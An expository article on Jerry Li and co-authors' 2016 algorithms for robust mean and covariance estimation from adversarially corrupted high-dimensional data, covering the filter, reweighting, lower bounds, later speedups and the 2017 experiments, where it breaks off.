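# Jerry Li's work on efficient robust statistics in high dimensions

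## The problem: estimating from corrupted data in many dimensions

In 2016 Jerry Li and five other computer scientists found a fast way to estimate the average and the spread of data with many variables when part of the data is wrong, even if an opponent chose the false values to do the most damage. The method's error depends on the fraction of the data that is bad and does not grow with the number of variables. Every earlier method with a proven guarantee either became impractically slow beyond a handful of variables or grew less accurate as variables were added. The work belongs to robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay near the truth when the data break the assumptions behind them. John Tukey and Peter Huber founded the field in the early 1960s.

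Li's co-authors were Ilias Diakonikolas and Alistair Stewart of the University of Southern California, Daniel Kane of the University of California San Diego, and Gautam Kamath and Ankur Moitra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The six list their names alphabetically rather than by contribution. Li was then a doctoral student at MIT and did part of the work as an intern at Microsoft Research Cambridge. After finishing the doctorate in 2018, Li held a fellowship at the Simons Institute and then worked at Microsoft Research. The University of Washington's *Jerry Li* profile now lists Li as an associate professor of computer science.

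The group first presented the result in October 2016 at the Symposium on Foundations of Computer Science (FOCS). A second paper by the same six, *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, followed at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2017. It reduced the amount of data the method needs and reported experiments. The SIAM Journal on Computing published the full version of the first paper, *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, by Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, in 2019. In May 2021, the magazine Communications of the ACM printed *Robustness Meets Algorithms*, also by Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues. This article is a condensed version of the 2016 paper, published as a research highlight, although people often call it a survey. It refers readers to a separate article by Diakonikolas and Kane for an overview of the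 field.

The journal version won the 2026 Gödel Prize, which the European Association for Theoretical Computer Science (EATCS) and SIGACT, the theory group of the Association for Computing Machinery, give each year for outstanding work in theoretical computer science. According to EATCS's *The 2026 Gödel Prize* (2026), the committee chose the paper because it settled the old question of whether an algorithm can efficiently learn a high-dimensional distribution from tampered data without losing accuracy as the dimension rises. The committee also highlighted the principle behind the algorithm, that bad points which shift the average noticeably must also produce abnormal variance, and credited the paper with helping to launch a field. Li's department, the Allen School (2026), dates the proof to 2019, which is the year of the journal version and three years after the conference paper.

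### The data and the adversary

Each data point is a list of d numbers, where d is the dimension. The mean lists the average of each coordinate. The variance of a single quantity is its average squared distance from its average, and data in d dimensions have a variance in every direction, including directions that mix several variables. The covariance matrix Σ, a d-by-d table, records all of these variances. The variance along a vector v of length 1 is vᵀΣv. The top eigenvector of Σ is the direction in which the data vary most, and the top eigenvalue is the variance in that direction. When Σ is the identity matrix, the variance is 1 in every direction.

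Most of the theory starts from Gaussian data, meaning data that follow a bell curve in every direction. Mean and covariance determine a Gaussian completely, so estimating them amounts to learning the whole distribution. The six authors use total variation distance to measure how well an estimate fits. This is the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For two Gaussians with identity covariance whose means lie a distance Δ apart, it equals 2Φ(Δ/2) − 1, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell curve assigns to values below t. When the means are 2 apart, the total variation distance is 0.68.

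*Lecture 2* (2025), from Li's course at the University of Washington, defines how the data is corrupted. The dataset starts as n independent samples from the true distribution. An adversary with unlimited computing power inspects all of them and replaces an ε fraction with any points it likes. The algorithm then receives the n points in arbitrary order, with nothing to show which were replaced. Such a dataset is called ε-corrupted. The remaining original samples are the clean points, and the replacements are the outliers.

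Huber's model, from the 1960s, is milder. Each sample comes from the true distribution with probability 1 − ε and otherwise from a fixed but arbitrary error distribution. The adversary can only add points, and it chooses the error distribution before seeing any data. In the newer model, the adversary can also delete points. Selective deletion biases the clean points that remain, so their average would be biased even if an algorithm found every outlier.

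Under either model, the fraction ε must be below one half, since otherwise the outliers could be mistaken for the real data. The clean points must also come from a reasonably well-behaved family of distributions, because without that assumption nobody can tell an outlier from a genuine extreme value.

Robust estimation is easy with one variable, because the median can replace the average. In *Finding patterns in corrupted data*, MIT News gives the example of 100 height measurements that cluster around 64 inches, except for one of 1,000 inches. That entry raises the average to about 73 inches but hardly moves the median, the middle value in sorted order.

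For a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and ε = 0.1, a Huber adversary moves the median furthest by putting all its outliers far to the right. The median is then the point t where 0.9 × Φ(t) = 0.5, which gives t ≈ 0.14. Under ε-corruption, the adversary can also take the tenth of the points it replaces from the far left, which moves the median to where Φ(t) − 0.1 = 0.5, or t ≈ 0.25. This matches the general bound Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε) in the University of Washington's *Lecture 1* (2025).

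No other method can guarantee an error below 0.25, however much data it has. *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, the first chapter of Diakonikolas and Kane's textbook, gives the argument. Two bell curves with means 0.51 apart have a total variation distance of 0.2. By changing a tenth of the probability, an adversary can turn either one into the same half-and-half mixture of the two. Someone who sees only the mixture can't tell which curve it came from, so their estimate must be off by at least half of 0.51 in one of the two cases. The same lower bound applies in any dimension. If running time is ignored, it can also be achieved up to a constant factor in any dimension, so an error that grows with d is a flaw in the method.

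### Why the obvious methods fail

Suppose the data are 40,000 points in d = 400 dimensions, drawn from a Gaussian with identity covariance and mean zero, and the algorithm does not know the mean. Without tampering, the average of the points would be about √(400/40,000) = 0.1 from the true mean. Now an adversary with ε = 0.1 replaces 4,000 randomly chosen points with copies of the point whose coordinates all equal 1, which is √400 = 20 from the true mean.

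A natural alternative, taking the median of each coordinate separately, does worse here than the plain average. In each coordinate, a tenth of the values now equal 1, which is above the middle, so each median shifts by about 0.14. That is harmless in one coordinate, but errors in different coordinates combine by Pythagoras's theorem, so the total error over 400 coordinates is 0.14 × √400 = 2.8. The average moves by 0.1 in each coordinate and by 2 in total.

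Discarding points that lie too far out removes absurd values, but it fails to solve the problem in many dimensions. The squared distance of a clean point from the mean is a sum of 400 squared deviations that average 1 each, so it is about 400, and the distance is about 20. Nearly all the clean points lie in a thin shell between 18 and 22 from the mean. The outliers are at distance 20, so any cut-off that keeps the clean points keeps them too, and the average of the remaining points is still off by about 2. Four thousand identical points would be easy to spot, but the adversary can scatter them slightly with almost the same effect. *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation*, the textbook's second chapter, presents this shell as the standard hard case because outliers inside it look ordinary individually and cause a large error only by all lying in the same direction. With a fixed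 ε, the error grows as ε√d.

The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data, is quick to compute and little affected by a single extreme value, but its error also grows with the square root of the dimension. Because it minimises the sum of distances, not squared distances, every data point pulls on it with the same strength however far away it is. In the 400-dimensional example, the outliers all pull in one direction with full strength, while the clean points surround the centre and their pulls mostly cancel out. If the estimate has moved a distance s towards the outliers, each clean point pulls it back with an average strength of only about s/20, where the 20 is √d. The two sides balance when 0.9 × s/20 = 0.1, that is, at s ≈ 2.2. Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016) prove the general statement in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*.

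One classical estimator, the Tukey median, does have the right accuracy. Tukey defined the depth of a candidate centre as the smallest number of data points on either side of any flat cut through it, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. If outliers drag a point off centre, some cut through it has too little data on one side, so its depth is low. The University of Washington's *Lecture 3* (2025) bounds the error for Gaussian data by Φ⁻¹(1/2 + 3ε) when samples are plentiful. At ε = 0.1 the bound is 0.84, regardless of the dimension d.

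The deepest point is hard to find. Computing the Tukey median of an arbitrary set of points is NP-hard, so a method that was fast on every dataset would also give fast methods for thousands of problems that computer scientists believe have none. The known exact methods take time exponential in d. A related approach, which takes one-dimensional medians along enough directions to cover the whole sphere, is also impractical, because if the number of directions doubles with each dimension, 400 dimensions need more than 10¹²⁰ of them. Decades before the 2021 article, Huber wrote of robust estimators in high dimensions, in a passage that the textbook reprints, "We might say they break down by failing to give a timely answer!" In the 2021 article, Diakonikolas and colleagues knew of no dataset with more than about six dimensions on which anyone had computed the Tukey median.

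Huber's pun refers to the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. It was long the field's main measure of robustness, but it is a poor guide in high dimensions. The coordinate-wise median has a breakdown point of 1/2, the best possible, in every dimension, while the Tukey median has one of only 1/3 for Gaussian data in two or more dimensions when the adversary can only add points. Yet in the example, the coordinate-wise median has an error of 2.8 and the Tukey median has an error of at most 0.84.

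### What the two groups proved in 2016

NP-hardness concerns the worst possible dataset. A dataset in which nine tenths of the points come from a Gaussian is far from arbitrary, so a fast algorithm could still exist for it. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that one does. Given an ε-corrupted set of samples from a Gaussian with unknown mean and covariance, their algorithm outputs a Gaussian whose total variation distance from the true one is at most a constant times ε·log^{3/2}(1/ε). It runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows like a fixed power of the dimension d rather than exponentially.

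This error bound is dimension-independent, meaning that the dimension d does not appear in it. The amount of data required does depend on d, at roughly d²/ε² samples (the first version needed d³/ε²). This has little to do with robustness, since learning a Gaussian's covariance takes on the order of d² samples even from uncorrupted data. The unspecified constant in the error bound matters more for anyone who wants a numerical value. The theorem guarantees that the error will be no worse in 4,000 dimensions than in 40, but it does not guarantee a small error when a tenth of the data is corrupted, since at ε = 0.1 the logarithmic factor alone is about 3.5. The group also proved weaker bounds for several other families. The error is of order √ε, up to a logarithmic factor, for lists of independent yes-or-no variables, and of order ε^{1/6} for certain mixtures of two such distributions.

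Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech independently reached a similar result and presented it at the same conference. Their algorithm first discards distant points or gives them less weight. It then splits the space in two according to how much the data vary in each direction. In the half with less variance, the plain average is accurate enough. The algorithm repeats the procedure in the other half until a single dimension remains, where it takes the median.

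For a Gaussian with identity covariance, Lai and colleagues guarantee an error in the mean of order ε√(log d). This grows very slowly with the dimension. Between d = 400 and d = 160,000, √(log d) rises from about 2.4 to 3.5, while √d rises from 20 to 400. The gap between the two groups' guarantees is wider when the covariance is unknown, because their main bound for the mean then scales with √ε, while the other group's scales with ε, up to logarithmic factors. If one per cent of the data are bad, √ε is 0.1 and ε is 0.01. The bound from Lai and colleagues also measures error against the largest variance in any direction. If the data spread widely in one direction and narrowly in another, it allows an error in the narrow direction that is large compared with the spread there, so it does not ensure a small total variation distance.

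In exchange, Lai, Rao and Vempala assumed less about the clean points. Their theorem for the mean requires only bounded fourth moments, which limit how heavy the tails can be, so it applies to many non-Gaussian distributions. The 2016 analysis by Li's group relied on the exact shape of the Gaussian and of the few other families it treated. The group's faster algorithm, the filter, looks for one direction in which the data vary too much and removes points that lie far out along it, without needing to divide the space.

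## Removing the outliers: how the filter works

### Moving the average creates variance

Outliers cannot move the average far without also inflating the variance. If a fraction ε of the points are outliers and they move the average by δ in some direction, they must lie about δ/ε away in that direction, on average. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so they add about ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to it. With ε = 0.1, an adversary that moves the average by 2 adds roughly 40 to a variance that should be 1.

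Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, prove this by splitting the variance along any direction into three parts:

total variance = (1 − ε) × clean variance + ε × outlier variance + ε(1 − ε) × gap²

The gap is the distance along that direction between the average of the clean points and the average of the outliers. The outliers' own variance cannot be negative, so the adversary cannot use it to cancel the last term, and a large gap makes the total large. Therefore, if the top eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is at most 1 + λ, the sample mean lies within a constant times √(ελ) of the true mean, plus a small term for deleted points. A normal-looking covariance matrix thus shows that the sample mean is close to the true mean, even if many outliers remain in the data. This check is fast because standard linear algebra finds the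 direction of greatest variance without searching through exponentially many candidates.

The term for deleted points arises because the clean points that survive the adversary are no longer a random sample. The proof relies on a property called stability, which means that whichever ε fraction of the clean points the adversary deletes, the rest still have nearly the right mean and variance in every direction. On a bell curve, the most extreme ε fraction of points lie at a distance of order √log(1/ε) from the centre. Deleting them on one side shifts the mean by order ε√log(1/ε), and deleting them on both sides lowers the variance by order ε log(1/ε). A sample of about d/ε² points is stable to this degree with high probability.

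### The filter step by step

A preliminary step discards any point that lies much further than √d from more than a 2ε fraction of the other points. With high probability, this removes no clean points. For Gaussian data with identity covariance, the filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues then repeats four steps:

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the current points.
2. Find the top eigenvalue and its eigenvector.
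3. If the top eigenvalue exceeds 1 by no more than a constant times ε log(1/ε), stop and output the mean.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean along the eigenvector. Find a distance beyond which there are far more points than clean data would produce, remove all the points beyond it, and return to step 1.

The pseudocode in the 2017 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues leaves out the 1 in step 3, comparing the top eigenvalue itself with a multiple of ε log(1/ε). Clean data have a variance of 1 in every direction, so for small ε the eigenvalue would never fall below that threshold. Their 2021 article compares the covariance matrix with the identity, as the proof requires.

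### Three attacks in 400 dimensions

In the earlier example, an adversary replaced a randomly chosen tenth of 40,000 points in 400 dimensions. Suppose all 4,000 outliers lie at distance a from the true mean in the same direction. The sample mean then moves by 0.1a, and the variance along that direction becomes 0.9 + 0.09a².

In the original attack, where a = 20, the outliers move the mean by 2 and raise the variance to 36.9. Along the top eigenvector, nearly all the clean points are within 4 of the true mean, while the outliers are at 20. A cutoff at any distance between 7 and 17 from the corrupted mean removes every outlier and almost certainly no clean points, so one pass is enough.

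A more careful adversary could choose a = 3 and give the outliers ordinary random values in the other 399 directions. The mean moves by 0.3 and the variance is 1.71, which is still conspicuous. The two groups now overlap, so no cut separates them perfectly. Suppose for simplicity that the eigenvector matches the direction of the attack exactly. Removing every point more than 2.5 from the corrupted mean eliminates all the outliers, which lie 2.7 away, and about 600 of the 36,000 clean points (under 2%). The cut removes slightly more clean points from one side than the other, which leaves the mean about 0.03 off in that direction. The variance falls to 0.90, so the filter makes no further cuts there.

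At a = 1, the filter can't detect the attack, because the variance along its direction is only 0.99. Even with 40,000 clean points, the sample covariance has a top eigenvalue of about 1.21 by chance, in some unrelated direction. But the attack does little harm, because it moves the mean by only 0.1, about as much as ordinary sampling error.

The most harmful attack that escapes the filter lies between these last two. If the constant in step 3 is 1, the filter stops when the top eigenvalue is below 1.23. Outliers at a = 1.9 keep it just under that limit and move the mean by 0.19. The adversary can do more damage by choosing which clean points to delete. Deleting the 4,000 leftmost clean points shifts the mean of the rest by 0.195. It also lowers their variance to 0.71, so the adversary can place outliers at 2.75 without exceeding the limit. The total shift is 0.9 × 0.195 + 0.1 × 2.75 ≈ 0.45,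 compared with the 0.25 that no method can rule out.

### Why the filter removes more outliers than clean points

On a bell curve with variance 1, at most a fraction 2exp(−T²/2) of the points lie further than T from the centre. In step 4, the filter looks for a T beyond which more than a fraction 8exp(−T²/2) of the points lie. Both formulas include small allowances for sampling error and for the error in the current mean. At most about a quarter of the points beyond this T can be clean, so at least about three quarters of the points the filter removes are outliers.

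A suitable T always exists if the top eigenvalue is large enough. If the data stayed below the limit at every distance, all but a negligible few of the outliers would lie within a distance of about √log(1/ε). The outliers would then add only about ε log(1/ε) to the variance, and the filter would already have stopped.

The test for "large enough" uses a conservative constant. At ε = 0.1, 8exp(−T²/2) drops below 0.1 only when T exceeds 2.96, so the formula as printed would not produce the cut at 2.5 in the example above. The guarantee still holds because its unspecified constant allows for errors of this size, but the experiments in the 2017 paper needed better-tuned thresholds.

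Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the process ends by counting the points by which the current dataset differs from the original clean sample. Each replacement initially counts twice, once for the missing original and once for the outlier, so the difference starts at no more than 2ε of the sample size. Every pass removes more outliers than clean points, so the difference shrinks by at least ε divided by d and some logarithmic factors. The filter therefore needs at most about d passes, up to logarithmic factors. The certificate remains valid throughout because the dataset never gets further from the clean sample than it was at the start. Each pass needs only an approximate eigenvector, which the filter can find by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the covariance matrix. This takes time nearly proportional to the size of the dataset.

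When the filter stops, the mean of the remaining points is within a constant times ε√log(1/ε) of the true mean. This follows from substituting λ = ε log(1/ε) into the certificate's √(ελ). The filter needs about d/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors. The 2016 analysis needed more because it required the clean sample to follow the Gaussian tail closely at every distance. In the 2017 paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues noticed that harmful outliers must make up roughly ε/T² of the data at some distance T, so the clean points beyond T only need to be rarer than that. This requirement is much weaker close to the centre, so a smaller sample can meet it.

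Allowing the filter to remove some clean points was new. Klivans, Long and Servedio had already used the top eigenvector to find outliers in 2009, when learning a linear classifier from maliciously altered examples. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that this earlier filter removed only outliers, so its error grew with the logarithm of the dimension. A threshold far enough out to keep every clean point also keeps many harmful outliers.

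### Reweighting the points instead

A second algorithm in the 2016 paper gives each point a weight instead of keeping or discarding it. The weights add up to 1, and none may exceed 1/((1 − ε)n), where n is the number of points. The cap stops the algorithm from relying on a small group of points but still allows the ideal choice of equal weights on the clean points and zero on the outliers. The algorithm looks for weights that make the weighted variance close to 1 in every direction. The same certificate then guarantees that the weighted mean is accurate to within a constant times ε√log(1/ε).

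If the true mean were known, this would be a standard convex problem. The variance around a known mean is linear in the weights, so any mixture of two acceptable sets of weights is also acceptable. The ellipsoid method can solve such problems by keeping a region that is certain to contain a solution and testing the weights at its centre. If they fail, the method cuts away the part of the region on the wrong side of a flat boundary. To draw the boundary, it needs a linear function that is larger for the failed weights than for the ideal ones.

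The true mean is unknown, so the algorithm uses the current weighted mean instead. If this is off by δ, measuring from it changes the variance by δ². But an error of δ also means that the outliers add about δ²/ε to the variance, which is ten times as much at ε = 0.1, so the algorithm can still find the direction of excess variance. It scores each point by its squared distance from the current mean along that direction, and the average score under a given set of weights is the linear function it needs.

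In the attack with a = 20, equal weights on all the points put the mean at 2. The average score is then 36.9, of which the outliers contribute 32.4. Under the ideal weights, the average score measured from the same wrong centre is 1 + 2² = 5. Any boundary between 5 and 36.9 lets the algorithm reject the equal weights without knowing the true mean.

Both methods run in polynomial time and have nearly the same error guarantee. Reweighting needed fewer samples in the original analysis, and it can handle extra constraints for harder problems. But it relies on the ellipsoid method, which is slow, and the filter became the usual choice in practice.

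### Estimating the covariance as well

So far, the covariance has been known, so any excess variance was a sign of outliers. Estimating an unknown covariance starts with the case where the mean is zero. Each entry of the covariance matrix is then the average, over the data points, of the product of two coordinates, so estimating the covariance amounts to estimating a mean in d² dimensions. Outliers that distort this mean must inflate the variance of the products, which depends on fourth powers of the data.

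It is hard to know how large that variance should be, because it depends on the covariance that the algorithm is trying to estimate. For Gaussian data, a classical identity due to Isserlis expresses this variance in terms of the covariance. In one dimension, it implies that if x has mean zero and variance σ², then x² has variance 2σ⁴. Suppose that the clean data have variance 1 and that a tenth of the dataset consists of outliers, half at +5 and half at −5. The mean does not change, but the variance rises to 3.4. If the data came from a Gaussian with variance 3.4, the variance of x² would be 2 × 3.4² ≈ 23. In the corrupted data it is about 54, and this mismatch reveals the outliers.

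To estimate the covariance, Diakonikolas and colleagues look for a quadratic function of the data whose variance is larger than Gaussian data would produce, and remove the points where that function takes extreme values. They measure the error relative to the true covariance, so a 10% error counts the same in a direction of large variance as in one of small variance. In d dimensions, the covariance filter achieves an error of order ε log(1/ε) from about d²/ε² samples. The mean filter's error has only the square root of that logarithm. The covariance error is larger because squares of Gaussian values have heavier tails than the values themselves, which makes outliers harder to detect. The covariance filter also needs much more computation, since with 400 variables the matrix of fourth moments has 160,000 rows and columns, or about 26 billion entries.

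For a Gaussian whose mean and covariance are both unknown, the group combines the two filters:

1. Pair up the points and subtract one from the other in each pair. The unknown mean cancels, and the differences have covariance 2Σ. A pair is spoiled if either of its points is an outlier, so the fraction of bad differences can reach 2ε.
2. Run the covariance filter on the differences and halve the result.
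3. Use the estimated covariance to rescale the data so that the variance is close to 1 in every direction, a step known as whitening.
4. Run the mean filter on the whitened data and undo the rescaling.

In step 4, the whitened data do not have exactly identity covariance, and the mean filter treats the discrepancy as extra corruption. This raises its effective ε to order ε log(1/ε), and the filter's own error adds another factor of √log(1/ε). This gives the total variation error of ε log^{3/2}(1/ε) in the main theorem of 2016. The covariance step sets the sample size at about d²/ε². The group later reduced the total error to ε log(1/ε).

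### Whether a fast algorithm can do better

For exactly Gaussian data, taking medians along exponentially many directions is impractical but achieves the optimal error, of order ε, with about d/ε² samples. The filter's error is larger by a factor of √log(1/ε), which is about 1.5 at ε = 0.1 and 3.0 at ε = 0.0001. If the clean data are only sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails are no heavier than a bell curve's, no method can avoid this factor, so the filter is optimal up to a constant.

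For exact Gaussians, three members of the group, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, found strong evidence that no fast algorithm can remove the factor. In *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (2017), they studied statistical query algorithms, which have no access to individual samples and can only obtain the average of a function over the data distribution, to within a chosen precision. The class includes methods based on eigenvectors, moments and local search, and the filter can also be written in this form. They proved that any such algorithm with an error substantially below ε√log(1/ε) needs either exponentially many queries or answers so precise that getting them from samples would take more than polynomial time.

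The proof uses corrupted data that follow a standard bell curve in every direction except one. In that hidden direction the true mean has shifted, but the adversary has arranged the corruption so that the average, the variance and several higher moments still match those of a standard bell curve. A variance test therefore cannot detect the corruption. Random projections also fail, because almost all of them look Gaussian. An algorithm would have to examine a still higher moment to detect it, and the number of entries to check grows as a correspondingly high power of d. A similar argument shows that the covariance filter's error of ε log(1/ε) is the best that a fast statistical query algorithm can achieve.

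The lower bound concerns running time, not the amount of data, and it might not apply to an algorithm that used individual samples in an essentially different way. When the paper appeared, however, every known algorithm with a useful guarantee for the problem fitted the statistical query framework or could easily be adapted to it. The same paper gives an algorithm that achieves an error of order ε in time of roughly d raised to a multiple of √log(1/ε). So although the lower bound is super-polynomial, this running time is polynomial in d for any fixed ε, with a power that increases slowly as ε shrinks.

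The barrier depends on the adversary being able to delete clean points, which lets it offset the traces its outliers leave. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017), which Li wrote with the same five coauthors as the 2016 paper, shows that the mean is easier to estimate if the adversary can inspect the clean points but only add to them. Its algorithm achieves an error of order ε in polynomial time, within a factor of about √2 of the best possible.

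Their improvement comes from examining many directions together. Along a single direction, an outlier at distance √log(1/ε) is hard to tell from a clean point in the tail. A clean point is very unlikely to lie that far out in many perpendicular directions at once, so a filter that combines them can remove outliers the original filter would miss. Only a logarithmic number of suspicious directions remain, few enough for the algorithm to search exhaustively. When the covariance is also unknown, Diakonikolas and colleagues still achieve an error of order ε, but the running time grows faster than any fixed power of 1/ε. They left open whether a fully polynomial algorithm exists for that case and thought finding one would take fundamentally new ideas.

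## Running it on real data: assumptions, settings and test results

### What to assume about the clean data

The basic filter requires a known covariance, but the data need not be exactly Gaussian. Diakonikolas and colleagues showed in 2017 that its error remains of order ε√log(1/ε) on sub-Gaussian data. Real data often have heavier tails, though, and users seldom know the covariance beforehand.

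The same paper therefore also considers data with bounded covariance, where the only assumption is that the variance in every direction is at most a known constant σ². A modified filter achieves an error of order σ√ε from about (d/ε) log d samples. With σ = 1 and constants ignored, this error is 0.32 when 10% of the data is bad and 0.10 when 1% is, compared with 0.15 and 0.02 under the sub-Gaussian assumption.

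The modified filter doesn't assume a bell curve, which would determine how many points should lie far from the mean, so it chooses its cutoff at random. After rescaling the data so that σ = 1, it stops if the top eigenvalue is at most 9. Otherwise it finds a, the largest distance of any point from the mean along the top eigenvector. It then draws a random number Z between 0 and 1, with density 2z so that larger values are more likely, and removes every point at distance Za or more.

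A point at distance t is then removed with probability (t/a)², which is proportional to its contribution to the variance. When the variance exceeds 9 and ε is small, clean points contribute at most about a quarter of it, so on average at least three outliers are removed for every clean point. An unlucky draw can still remove many clean points. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 5/6, the clean points removed never exceed 9ε of the sample. At ε = 0.1 this bound is 90% of the sample, so it is informative only for much smaller ε.

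If the user knows only that the covariance is bounded, no algorithm can improve on an error of √ε by more than a constant factor. Suppose 99% of the clean distribution sits at zero and 1% at distance 10 in some direction. In that direction, the variance is about 1 and the mean is 0.1. An adversary with ε = 0.01 can replace the distant points with zeros, and the result looks exactly like clean data with mean zero.

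### The cost of an unknown covariance

Few real datasets are that extreme, and lighter tails make a smaller error possible in principle. In *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026) describe the tails by the highest power p for which the average p-th power of the deviations is bounded in every direction. The best possible error is then of order ε^{1−1/p}. For ε = 0.01, that is 0.10 with p = 2 and 0.03 with p = 4. But when the covariance is unknown, filtering and reweighting methods guarantee only an error of order √ε, no matter how light the tails are.

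If a fraction ε of the data are outliers and they move the mean by δ, they add about δ²/ε to the variance. Suppose the user knows only that the variance is at most 1, but the true variance in some direction is 0.5. Outliers can then add another 0.5 in that direction, and the variance test will not detect them. With ε = 0.01, that is enough to move the mean by about 0.07.

For Gaussian data, the covariance filter gets around this by estimating the covariance first, which takes about d²/ε² samples. Sum-of-squares methods, which solve very large optimisation problems over matrices, extend the idea to some other distributions. According to Oliveira and colleagues, these methods reach the optimal error, but they need a stronger condition on the tails and a sample size that grows as d to a power proportional to p. Statistical query lower bounds suggest that no efficient method can beat an error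 of √ε with substantially fewer than d² samples.

Li and Samuel Hopkins found another kind of evidence in *How Hard Is Robust Mean Estimation?* (2019), which connects the problem to one about graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. The Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis says it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs containing a small set of points that almost no edges leave from graphs in which every set of that size expands well, meaning that almost all its edges lead out of it. Looking for outliers is similar, because it involves searching for a small group of data points that all deviate in the same direction.

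The hypothesis has two versions, which the literature tends to treat as interchangeable. One concerns sets of a single fixed size, and the other covers all sets up to a given size. Hopkins and Li use the first to show hardness for problems about resilience, the property that deleting any small fraction of the data barely moves the mean. Bounded moments amount to resilience at every scale, so they need the second version for problems about bounded moments. Their evidence concerns worst-case datasets. Random samples from a well-behaved distribution may be easier to handle, as they turned out to be in 2016 for the problem the Tukey median solves.

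Nobody had settled the Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis by late 2026. *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), a November paper on spanning trees, still assumes it. In October OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the related Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, was fairly sure the proof was correct, but said that apparently no human had understood it yet. *Graph Partitioning with Demands* (2026) still treats the conjecture as an assumption, because the version of the proof in the proof-checking language Lean leaves a step unproved. Even a complete proof of the conjecture would not settle the hypothesis, which implies the conjecture but is not known to follow from it.

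The fraction of bad data also limits the choice of method. Oliveira and colleagues analyse simple methods derived from the 2016 reweighting algorithm. Each step computes one top eigenvector and shifts weight away from points far out along it. The user sets the fraction of the total weight that the method may remove to slightly above ε, and the guarantees hold only if this fraction is below 1/3. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt had already shown that at 1/3 or above, such a method can get stuck at weights that no small change improves but that are arbitrarily far from the best ones. Oliveira and colleagues saw the same threshold in numerical experiments with all four methods they studied. Below it, their methods adapt to the tails without the user having to specify p. They reach the optimal error if the covariance is known or if the variance is the same in every direction.

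### Tuning the cut

When Diakonikolas and colleagues ran a direct implementation of the 2016 filter, it removed no outliers in many realistic settings. The earlier attack with outliers at distance 3 shows how this can happen. The outliers lie 2.7 from the corrupted mean, but the published pseudocode first subtracts an allowance for error in the mean, 3√(ε(λ − 1)), where λ is the top eigenvalue. Here the allowance is 0.8, which leaves T = 1.9. The filter's limit on the fraction of points beyond that distance is 8exp(−T²/2), which is 1.3. A fraction cannot exceed 1, so the filter keeps the outliers.

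One of the two practical changes in the 2017 paper is to measure distances along the eigenvector from the median instead of the mean. In this example, the outliers shift the mean by 0.3 but the median by only 0.14.

The other change is to tune the limit on how many points may lie far out. For the covariance filter, the main part of this limit has the form C₁exp(−C₂T). The program guesses C₂, runs the filter and counts the points removed. It then loosens the limit if the filter removed too many points, or tightens it if too few, and tries again. This binary search ends when the filter removes between ε/2 and 3ε/2 of the data, or when the search has run for too long. (The paper reverses the direction of this adjustment, because a larger C₂ lowers the limit and makes the filter remove more points.) Diakonikolas and colleagues report that tuning drastically improved accuracy and let the filter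 work in both low and high dimensions.

The user has to guess ε, the fraction of bad data. Entering 0.1 sets a target of removing between 5% and 15% of the data. If only 1% is bad, at least four fifths of the points removed to meet that target will be clean. Guessing too low is riskier. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, warn that in theory the error can then be arbitrarily large. In their tests, the best estimators were not very sensitive to the setting as long as it was at least the true fraction.

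### Scoring many directions at once

Each pass of the filter is fast but examines only one direction, and an adversary can spread outliers over d perpendicular directions. The filter may then need d passes, which take about nd² time in total for a dataset with nd entries.

Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, replace the single direction with a weighted combination of all of them. Each point xᵢ gets the score

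(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ U (xᵢ − μ), where U = exp(αΣ) / tr exp(αΣ).

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the current data, exp is the matrix exponential, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Each eigenvector of Σ has a weight proportional to exp(α × the variance along it), and the score is the weighted average of the point's squared distances from the mean along the eigenvectors.

The setting α controls how much extra weight the score gives to suspicious directions. At α = 0, all directions count equally, and the score is the squared distance from the mean divided by d. This score misses outliers that lie at an ordinary distance but all in the same direction. As α grows without limit, only the top eigenvector counts, as in the filter. For an intermediate case, suppose two of 400 directions have variances of 3 and 2.9 and the rest have a variance of 1. With α = 4, the two suspicious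 directions receive 55% and 37% of the weight, and the other 398 share the remaining 7%. Outliers in either direction therefore get high scores in the same pass. The method runs on ordinary computers and is called "quantum" because U comes from an entropy formula that physicists use for quantum states.

Calculating the matrix exponential exactly would be slow, so Dong and colleagues approximate the scores to within 1% using random projections and a series expansion. This brings the total running time down to nd, up to logarithmic factors. The fastest earlier methods took about nd² or nd/ε⁶, and at ε = 0.1 the factor 1/ε⁶ is a million. The error guarantees match the filter's, both for data with bounded covariance and for sub-Gaussian data with identity covariance. The full algorithm also reuses scores from earlier rounds, which the proof of these guarantees relies on. Oliveira and colleagues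 still described it in 2026 as the fastest method of its kind.

### The 2017 experiments

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested the tuned filter on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. To test mean estimation, they set ε = 0.1 and generated 10d/ε² Gaussian samples in 100 to 400 dimensions, which is 400,000 points in 400 dimensions. The true mean was 1 in every coordinate. Half of the outliers had coordinates of 0 or 1 at random, and the other half were zero except in two coordinates, one of which could be as large as 12. The group compared each estimate with the average of the clean points.

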